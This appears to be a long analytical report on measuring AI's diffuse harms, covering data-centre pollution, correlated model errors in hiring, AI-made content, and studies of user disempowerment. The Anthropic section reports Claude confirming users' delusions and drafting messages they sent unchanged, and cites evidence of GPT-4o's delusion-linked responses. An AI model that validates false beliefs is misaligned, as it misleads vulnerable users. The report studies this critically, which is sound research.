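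More than 80% of the estimated deaths occur outside Mississippi, the state that authorised the turbines. This affects whether pollution controls appear worth their cost. Selective catalytic reduction, which converts nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into harmless nitrogen and water, cuts emissions per unit of electricity by about nine-tenths. On new turbines over 30 years, it avoids harm worth about one and a half times its cost. If a regulator counts only a turbine's temporary stay at one site, or only harm inside Mississippi, it costs more than the harm it avoids. Qiang and colleagues propose emission standards that continue to apply when a turbine moves to another site, which would remove the incentive to classify it as temporary.

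### What AI changes elsewhere

Southaven's pollution can be traced to a particular site and owner, but many environmental effects of AI would not be traceable in this way. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment by Germany's informatics society, defines systemic environmental risks as large-scale harms to the climate, biodiversity, fresh water and other Earth systems that arise less from AI's own footprint than from its use throughout the economy.

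Their framework has three levels, which farming illustrates. The first is structural conditions, such as private companies that hold most of the data and earn most from large, wealthy farms. These conditions feed the second level, mechanisms that amplify risk. For example, software trained on industrial farms may give poor advice about local crops, and farmers who come to depend on it may find it hard to stop. The third is visible impacts, such as single-crop fields replacing a varied landscape and growers forgetting traditional techniques. These impacts can reinforce the structural conditions, since a more uniform landscape suits the software better.

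The assessment finds similar pathways in other industries. Oil companies use AI to find and extract deposits, and one interviewee fears this will keep them competitive for longer, much as fracking did. Recommendation systems and targeted advertising encourage people to buy more. In recycling plants, operators can set sorting robots to favour speed over accuracy, which leaves more contamination in the recycled material.

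These pathways are plausible, but Schön and colleagues don't estimate how much damage they do. They reviewed the literature without a systematic protocol and interviewed six experts, two for each case study, to illustrate the framework. Their claim that the risk lies mostly outside the data centre follows partly from their definition, which excludes direct resource use. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure the effects of direct resource use and of these pathways in the same units.

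They recommend compulsory assessments of systemic environmental risk before developers release models or build major infrastructure. Until there are agreed indicators, these assessments could easily become as vague as the platforms' reports on civic discourse.

### Rebound effects and missing baselines

A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency makes something cheaper or easier and people therefore use more of it. Economists express it as

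R = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

If routing software cuts the fuel needed per parcel by 20%, and faster delivery leads people to order 10% more, total fuel use falls to 0.8 × 1.1, or 88% of its old level. The saving is 12% instead of 20%, so 40% of the expected saving is lost, which is called a rebound of 40%. If orders rise by 25%, the saving disappears. If they rise by more, the software increases fuel use, a result known as Jevons' paradox after the economist who described it for coal in 1865. People can also spend the money or time they save on another activity that uses fuel, such as a flight.

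AI's own energy use may follow this pattern. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. On those figures, computing work must have grown about fifteenfold. Some of that growth came from better models that people would have wanted even at the old price, and some from companies training new models, so not all of it is a rebound. Separating these causes requires knowing how much people would have used AI had it stayed expensive. The parcel example has the same problem, because online orders were rising anyway. A delivery company could test how much it contributed to that rise by introducing faster delivery in randomly chosen towns.

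Even baseline data on biodiversity are often missing. A German data expert told Schön and colleagues that volunteers record birds mostly along roads and paths, so maps of sightings partly reflect where the volunteers went. Consultants survey wildlife before construction projects, but usually only the client sees the results. If insects decline around farms that use AI-guided machinery, the cause may be pesticides, drought or crop prices rather than the machinery. Comparing farms is also difficult, because those that buy such machinery tend to be large and already differ from their neighbours, and because insects and chemicals move between fields. A good study would need surveys of many farms from before the machinery arrived.

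### Counting the benefits

AI can also reduce environmental damage, for example by adjusting an industrial process to waste less heat. The IEA estimates that known applications could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. This is nearly four times the electricity that all data centres are expected to use in 2030.

The comparison makes AI look better than it should, because data centres' consumption can largely be estimated from meters and construction plans, while the savings depend on companies overcoming barriers such as missing data and a lack of skilled staff. The IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4% by 2035. If all the savings materialised and did not overlap with that estimate, the net effect would be between a 2% fall and a 1% rise in demand. Government energy policy would affect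 demand far more in either case.

Avoided emissions are as hard to attribute as biodiversity loss, since they are the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the software. A factory might have replaced its old boiler anyway. The software company, the factory and the electricity supplier may also each claim the same tonne of avoided emissions. A developer that counts the emissions its tools save in factories should also count those from the oil they help to extract. Claims about a single building are the easiest to check, because its owner can switch the software on and off in randomly chosen weeks and compare the meter readings. That would measure the direct saving well, but not the emissions that result from how the owner spends the money saved.

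## Shared models and AI-made content in the information ecosystem

A test of one AI system can measure how often it makes mistakes, but it can't show whether competing systems make the same mistakes about the same people, or how millions of AI-generated pages and songs affect shared knowledge and culture. Investigators need data from many organisations to measure either effect.

### People whom every system fails

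When most employers rely on the same model, the same applicants can lose out everywhere, much as banks that own the same assets can fail together. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of homogeneous outcomes. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share one would expect if the systems failed independently:

H = (share failed by all k systems) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

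where f₁ is the failure rate of the first system, f₂ that of the second, and so on.

Suppose the same people apply to three employers, and each employer rejects 20% of them. If the employers decide independently, 0.8% of applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) will be rejected by all three. If the actual figure is 8%, the ratio of actual to expected shared rejections is 10. The maximum ratio is 25, which occurs when all three employers reject the same people. An audit of any one employer would find a 20% rejection rate in each of these cases.

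Bommasani and colleagues also tested what causes the overlap. Models that shared training data usually failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source, although the two groups had nearly identical error rates. Sharing a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks) had mixed effects. In tests on face photos, failures overlapped less among models built on a shared foundation model than among models trained from scratch. Auditors therefore have to measure the overlap because they can't infer it from a list of suppliers.

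Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft on 11 datasets, with three systems for each. On all 11, the three systems failed together more often than independence predicts. The ratios below follow from their error rates:

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | Expected to defeat all three | Actually defeated all three | Ratio |
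|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| Recognising spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Recognising spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 |

The last row has by far the highest ratio but the fewest victims. When systems are accurate, the expected overlap in their failures is tiny, so even a few shared failures produce a very high ratio. The ratio should therefore be published alongside the share of people failed.

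Improving one system did little to help the people whom every system failed. On average, only 10% of the cases a system improved on were ones that both of its rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have improved on. In one year, Amazon's tool for judging whether a text is positive or negative fixed 78 errors that its rivals shared, but made 78 new errors that they also shared.

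Some cases are hard, and any system may fail on a blurred photograph. Toups and colleagues found that shared failures were more common where human annotators disagreed, but all three systems also failed on some images that people found easy. People make shared errors too. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' results overlapped even more than those of two AI models. However, the models' shared failures were concentrated on the darkest skin, while the doctors' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone.

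### Language models with the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

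Random choice is a low benchmark because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so students taking the same exam would also agree more often than chance. More worryingly, more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern has continued, buying from a different supplier offers less protection against shared errors as models improve.

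Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers that were hiring for the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly selected language model, about 20% received none, though some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

### Four million job applications

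For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of recommendations that a single vendor, pymetrics, made to 156 employers. Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The vendor's models used the results to recommend or reject each applicant for a position.

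Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. The average rejection rate was 41.8%. If each position had rejected people independently at that rate, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Part of the reason for the gap is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so poor results can also count against them in later applications.

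The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Each applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models. But applicants would have to apply for about 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether human recruiters produce the same pattern by reanalysing an experiment in which other researchers had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment overlapped no more than chance predicts, so the team suggests that the excess overlap may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters had designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing, which left employers few differences in quality to agree on.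 Real applicants vary a great deal, and the pymetrics data contain no independent measure of ability with which to account for that variation.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models from different developers choose between pairs of invented applicants. They gave the same profile different names and graduation dates to signal race, gender and age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it.

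Post-training also made the models better at matching skills to vacancies, so much of the extra agreement may come from the ten models correctly identifying the weaker candidate. The share of applicants rejected by all ten models ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on race, gender and age, mainly because post-training made the models less favourable to older people. Skills cannot explain these differences, because the profiles were otherwise the same. The models were small enough to run on a single chip, and employers may use larger ones that behave differently.

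### When shared errors do no extra harm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the claim that shared algorithms shut more people out of work. They point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one however employers choose. When employers hire in turn from the same ranking, the first takes the top candidate and the second takes the runner-up, so rejection by one doesn't mean rejection by all. The simulation by Kim and colleagues partly supports their argument. A shared model left more applicants without interviews, but those who found jobs got employers they liked better, because favoured applicants could choose among several offers.

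This argument is strong for a single round of hiring but weaker over many rounds. If employers use the same ranking year after year, the same ten people may stay unemployed, and long-term unemployment damages their health and makes later employers less willing to hire them. The argument also doesn't apply to services such as medical diagnosis or speech recognition, where a correct result for one person doesn't reduce anyone else's chance of getting one.

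In some settings, overlap makes no difference or even helps. If each patient visits only one hospital, the number of wrong diagnoses is the same whether or not hospitals make the same errors. If a payment has to pass three fraud checks that each wrongly block 20% of honest customers, independent checks would block 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of them at least once. Checks with identical errors would block only 20%.

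Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. An employer with its own ranking may notice a good candidate whom others missed, but one that uses the shared ranking repeats their mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proved that employers can collectively make worse decisions with a shared algorithm even if it is more accurate than the method any one of them would otherwise use. Combining several algorithms into one could recover the lost information, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is feasible.

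### What an auditor would need

An auditor can calculate the ratio without seeing inside the models, but needs each person's results from several organisations, linked by a common identifier. Without linked records, an auditor can compare only groups, such as applicants of different races. In the 2022 experiments, that approach missed most of the overlap between individuals. To judge whether a high ratio is harmful, the auditor also needs some independent evidence of who was qualified or which answers were correct.

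Employers can't see one another's decisions, so vendors are the most practical source of data. Auditors who get this data should analyse each position separately. Across all its positions, the vendor pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. This passes the usual American test for possible discrimination, which requires every group's rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. But about 11% of the individual positions failed that test for Black applicants.

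The vendor supplied these records voluntarily and had no right to veto the findings. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing records. They suggest that regulators use their investigative powers to obtain such data, and that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access like the one in the Digital Services Act.

### Questions, visits and web pages

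Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, are public records that anyone can search and correct. A chatbot's answer usually helps only the person who asked. If people stop contributing to the public sites, everyone loses a resource, including the companies that train models on it.

Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites. Those sites were Russian and Chinese ones, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was not yet much use. The comparison matters because Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT, which some users blamed on its strict moderators. If Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions, the true effect was larger. Researchers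 can't easily repeat the comparison now, because chatbots are good at mathematics and available almost everywhere.

The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It had noticed unusually high traffic in May and June, then improved its bot detection and found that much of it came from bots disguised as people. The foundation attributes the fall to AI and search engines that answer questions directly, and to younger people looking for information on social video platforms. A comparison with the previous year can't separate these causes. Fewer visits don't make the articles worse, though they may eventually mean fewer volunteers and donors.

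Estimates of AI-written web text depend on software that guesses who wrote a page. The marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles and found that AI-written ones reached about half of new articles in late 2024, then levelled off. In its tests the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with a model. The true share follows from

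true share = (flagged share − a) / (1 − a − b)

where a is the rate of false alarms and b the rate of misses. If the detector flags 50% of articles, the true share is about 48%. But people edit AI drafts and use models that the detector's makers never tested. If it misses 30% of AI-written articles, the true share is about 70%. The levelling off could therefore mean that publishers stopped adding AI text, or that their AI text became harder to detect.

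### Supply and exposure on Deezer

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has run a detector for fully AI-generated tracks since January 2025. Deezer's figures below show the growth in supply and come from *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), a November update (2025), *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

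| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | about 77,000 |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| July 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

AI tracks have tripled while other uploads have not clearly declined, so in this period AI music mostly added to the supply instead of replacing human work.

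People listen to little AI-generated music. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) reports that AI tracks exceed half of uploads on peak days but make up only 1 to 3% of streams. Even that share overstates human listening. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reports that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 may have been fraudulent, typically faked to collect royalties. If 85% still are, human listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams.

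Exposure looks much larger when measured by playlists instead of streams. In a survey by Deezer (2026) and the polling firm Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought that their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but Deezer's internal data show that 57% of people have some. This can be true even if the share of streams is much smaller, because one AI song in a playlist of 300 is enough to count. The playlist figure is therefore better for estimating how many people AI music reaches, and the share of streams for estimating how much of it they hear.

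Deezer has identified more than 42 million tracks as AI-made and keeps them out of its recommendations, and new songs by unknown people get few plays anyway, so low exposure doesn't show that listeners reject AI music. A fair comparison would be with new human-made tracks that Deezer also did not recommend. In a blind test with two AI songs and one human song, 97% of people could not tell the difference, so AI tracks might get a much higher share of streams on a service that recommended them normally. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reports that AI bands on Spotify have millions of streams and don't tell listeners how they made the music.

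Deezer's upload statistics also depend on the accuracy of its detector. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports the company's claim that it filters out 99.9% of AI-made music. But according to Michigan Public (2025), Deezer's researchers have acknowledged that the tool recognises songs only from certain generators and that people can evade it. Deezer counts any song the tool misses as human-made, so no one can work out the number of missed songs from its upload statistics alone. To measure how often the tool fails, someone would have to submit songs from new generators and count how many go undetected.

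Since July 2026 Deezer has also been deleting AI tracks linked to fraud and those that nobody has played for six months. The share of AI music in the catalogue could therefore fall even while people upload more of it than ever. Researchers tracking the trend need the upload records from before the deletions.

### Models trained on model-made data

Much AI-made content may end up in the training data of later models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect in a 2024 paper in *Nature* by training a small language model on Wikipedia text, training a second on the first one's output, and continuing for several generations. Rare material disappeared first, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round of training, quality declined much less.

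Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that the result depends heavily on discarding old data. In a simple statistical model where each generation's data replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, reaching ten times the original after ten. When new data is added to the old instead, the error never exceeds about 1.6 times the original (π²/6). They found the same contrast in experiments with language models and image generators.

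The web is closer to the second case, since most old pages stay available and developers filter what they collect. The feared general collapse has not happened, and models have improved greatly since 2024 even though developers deliberately train them on a lot of model-made data. A narrower worry remains about new subjects. A model can learn an old programming language from years of public questions on Stack Overflow, but a language that appears in 2027 may never build up such a record.

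## Anthropic's study of disempowerment in Claude conversations

Unlike Stack Overflow's public questions, conversations with a chatbot stay with the company that runs it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has searched its own records for a gradual harm in which people let a chatbot shape what they believe, value and do until their judgement is no longer really their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025.

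### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure someone who loves the forest into putting the economy first. A person short of time might also submit a public comment drafted by the chatbot that doesn't reflect their view.

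Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. For example, someone who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars still gets where they want to go.

A person's authentic values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the team measured "disempowerment potential", the features of a conversation that make disempowerment possible. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient, which exists even when the doctor gives excellent advice. This potential can be counted, but it is only an indirect measure of harm.

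### How the software rated conversations

To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded those with malicious users and those where disempowerment was unlikely to arise, such as most coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For effects on users' beliefs, "mild" includes leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected, while "severe" includes confirming a delusion about a government plot. Software then grouped similar conversations and described each group, and the researchers read these descriptions instead of the conversations.

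Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the study, gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Distorted beliefs are the most common type of severe disempowerment, but when moderate cases are included, distorted actions are nearly twice as common as distorted beliefs.

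In the severe cases about beliefs, Claude typically agreed with what the user already suspected and rarely introduced the false idea itself. For instance, it answered "CONFIRMED" when users claimed that intelligence services were stalking them. In the cases about actions, it often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged.

On a test set, more than 95% of the software's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard for rare events. The software rated about 4,100 conversations per million as moderate belief distortion and 770 as severe. If 400 of those severe cases were really moderate, about half of the severe ratings would be wrong, but all 400 errors would still count as agreement with the human. The first filter also missed just over a tenth of the relevant conversations, which lowers the measured rates. Sharma and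 colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

### From a rate to a number of people

On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a pattern found in 1 of every 1,000 conversations occurs 100,000 times a day. Sharma and colleagues do this calculation for severe distortion of beliefs and estimate about 76,000 conversations a day. This is an estimate of conversations, so it doesn't show how many people were involved or how many were harmed.

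The team looked at each conversation in isolation, although the same person can have many, so the number of people affected is unknown. The 76,000 daily conversations could come from 15,000 people who each have five a day all year, or from 28 million people who each have one a year. The 15,000 would be a small group in serious trouble, whom a company could try to identify and help. If the conversations were spread across 28 million people, any harm would be diffuse.

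The software also rated the potential for disempowerment, not whether it happened. It did find signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million) and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270). Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But the software may also count polite agreement as belief, and when real cases are this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can raise the count by more than missed cases lower it.

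The study also has no baseline for life without the assistant. Someone who asks Claude whether their partner is a narcissist might otherwise have asked a friend or a fortune-teller and got an equally confident answer. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, but people in a crisis look for help, so this rate is weak evidence of Claude's effect on them. Anthropic could get a useful counterfactual by randomly assigning consenting users to either the usual Claude or a version that more often asks what they themselves want, then asking both groups months later which decisions they regret.

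Claude's rates also may not apply to other chatbots, because people may use them for different topics. About 8% of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. If relationships and lifestyle made up 5% of conversations on one chatbot and 20% on another, that topic would add 0.4 percentage points to the first one's overall rate and 1.6 to the second's, even if both behaved identically.

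### A rise with several explanations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, which protects users but leaves researchers without older conversations for comparison. To look for a trend, the team used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which the company keeps longer. The share of these with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025.

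A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the increase, because the share also rose within those topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating it.

Better models alone could produce the rise. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are complaints about plain mistakes and 30 are disempowering. If a new model halves the mistakes, 750 ratings remain, and the disempowering share goes from 3% to 4% although those 30 conversations are unchanged.

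Replaying old conversations would help separate changes in the model from changes in its users. *DelusionEval* (2026) compares several of OpenAI's GPT models on excerpts from the chats of 18 people. GPT-4o showed delusion-linked behaviour 18.4 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and leaving out any one participant hardly changed the gap. Data from 18 people can't establish how common the behaviour is, but the comparison does show that it depends on the model. Anthropic could run its 2024 and 2025 models on identical messages from the conversations it has kept.

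### High ratings for risky conversations

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, partly because the software identified these cases by expressions of regret. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations highly.

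User satisfaction is therefore a poor indicator of this harm and a risky target for training. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people will like, then use it to train the chatbot. Sharma's team tested one preference model on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest from up to 32 candidates barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so a developer who relied on it wouldn't fix the problem.

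### When only the company has the logs

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the 1 in 1,300 figure. The company deserves some credit for publishing unflattering results, which a competitor could avoid by not studying the problem, but it also chose the definition and the week of conversations to study.

OpenAI has done similar work. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, but only 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The rates differ fivefold only because one counts users and the other counts messages. Anthropic counts conversations, so the two companies' figures can't show which chatbot has the larger problem. The clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which limits how accurate any automated rating can be. OpenAI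 also warns that its later figures may not be comparable with these, because it keeps refining its methods. It could solve this by running the old and new methods side by side for a few months.

Independent researchers have much more limited data. Many use WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) counts 2.5 million usable WildChat conversations from 1.8 million internet addresses, or 1.4 per address, which is far too few to follow most people over time. It also excludes everything after August 2024 because of suspicious spikes in traffic, so it covers models that few people still use. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 chats donated by users of companion apps and kept 145 after removing role-play and very short chats. Donors choose which chats to share, and presumably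 withhold the most embarrassing ones.

Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, so another developer could run the same test on its own logs. Outsiders could also write their own classifier and have each company run it and release only the totals, which would avoid giving them access to anyone's messages. Companies are unlikely to agree to this unless regulators require it, perhaps as part of the data access that the Digital Services Act already provides.

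### The much larger claim

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the study, had earlier co-written a paper with a far more ambitious thesis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions depend on human participation. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and a culture that ruined its own members would have had trouble surviving. Both constraints weaken as AI takes over the work. Losses in one area can then speed up losses in another, for example if firms that need few workers use their profits to lobby for laws that favor such firms. Each step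 may be sensible for whoever takes it, since a company that refuses to automate can lose out to competitors that automate.

Sharma and colleagues see a link to their own study. Before AI replaces people outright, people working with AI will compete with people working alone. If those working with AI win because they are faster, but mostly pass on what the AI wrote, more and more of the economy will run on judgements that no person really made.

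Conversation logs would still miss most of this process. When a company's purchasing software negotiates with a supplier's software, there is no user whose beliefs could be distorted. A translator who has lost her clients may ask Claude for help with a job application and get excellent, honest advice. The study's software would rate her conversation "none", although the thesis is about people like her.

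### Indicators of lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators, all of which are hard to use:

| Proposed indicator | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | National accounts divide income between workers and owners, not between people and machines |
| Share of corporate decisions that AI makes | Ten thousand automatic refunds would outnumber one merger |
| Share of content that AI makes | Much of it may have almost no audience, as on Deezer |
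| Complexity of legislation | Laws can grow longer for reasons unrelated to AI |

The researchers acknowledge that they have no external reference point for judging such figures. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) tracks related statistics, such as investment in AI, adoption by firms and the number of robots, but does not estimate what AI caused. These statistics measure how far AI has spread, not how much influence people have lost. For example, a firm can use AI throughout its operations while its managers still check the AI's work and overrule it.

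Planted errors would test influence more directly. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to recommend decisions, and an auditor adds 50 wrong recommendations a year and reverses any that caseworkers approve before they affect a claimant. If caseworkers catch 40 of them in 2027 and 10 in 2030, human oversight has become much weaker, even though caseworkers still sign every decision. For the state as a whole, the share of revenue from taxes on work is a rough indicator of how much a government depends on its workers. Many countries have published this figure for decades, so it has a baseline that chatbot logs lack, but changes in tax policy also affect it.

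Culture may be the hardest area to monitor. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment is hidden from the people it affects, because it changes the preferences they would use to judge it. Users' high ratings of conversations involving distorted beliefs fit this idea. But if contentment also counts as a sign of disempowerment, no survey could refute the claim. Testing it would require an outside check, such as whether people stand by their choices after a few months without the chatbot.

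### Objections to the thesis

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions the economic step. It argues that if human labour becomes worthless, income will flow to the owners of capital, who are people. Owners with loyal AI advisers would notice if they were losing control, and only a few governments and companies would have to agree to stop it. The essay therefore considers it more likely that a small elite would hold extreme power, unless the AI systems themselves were pursuing the wrong goals. It estimates that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-behaved AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

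This is a strong objection to the claim about all of humanity, but little comfort to the majority, who own almost no capital. Average human influence could stay high while nearly everyone's share fell, so investigators should track who owns AI companies and who can overrule their systems.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People also resist, organise and change course, sometimes just because they expect a technology to arrive. The lawsuit over the turbines in Southaven is a small example. These responses make a smooth, unopposed slide less plausible, though Jedlička expects the resistance to bring serious conflict.

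*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that handing decisions to AI may also be good for people if the AI decides better and in their interest. The essay adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that we will later understand it better and have more capable AI to help. This is a reasonable argument for postponing drastic measures, but it doesn't justify waiting to record how often people overrule AI.

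## A panel of 272 experts, and counts of AI incidents

Nobody has outcome data for a harm as broad as gradual disempowerment, but governments and companies still have to decide which risks to spend money on first. They can ask experts how bad each risk might become, or count the harmful events that journalists have reported.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and repeated rounds help clear up disagreements that are really about definitions. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them.

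Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 were eligible to rate lack of transparency and only 34 to rate environmental harm. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI, and under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

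### Deaths, dollars and democracy on one scale

The severity scale covers ten types of harm. These are three of them, without the lowest level, "negligible":

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | None, but some injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
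| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any type reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. The ratings therefore depend heavily on how the scale equates different harms, which it does inconsistently. At the bottom of "substantial", one death is equated with a loss of $1 million. At the bottom of "catastrophic", a million deaths are equated with a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, so financial loss is by far the easiest way for a risk to reach the top level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity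 to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The scale also has no level for a $50 billion loss, because the team raised the threshold for catastrophic losses from $10 billion after a pilot test without changing the range for "severe". The online campaign alleged in Romania would count as "minor" under the wording of the democracy column, the same level as the theft of an expensive car.

The money column makes the scale especially ambiguous for diffuse harms. If two million people, roughly one in 1,800 of the world's workers, each lost a year's pay of $50,000 because of AI, the total loss would be $100 billion. An expert who counted lost wages could therefore reasonably consider a catastrophe likely, while one who pictured mass deaths would consider it remote. One panellist quoted by the trade site PPC Land called the question "severely flawed" because a year's unemployment for 200 graphic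 designers would pass the $1 million mark.

### What the panel answered

The percentages are the panel's average estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
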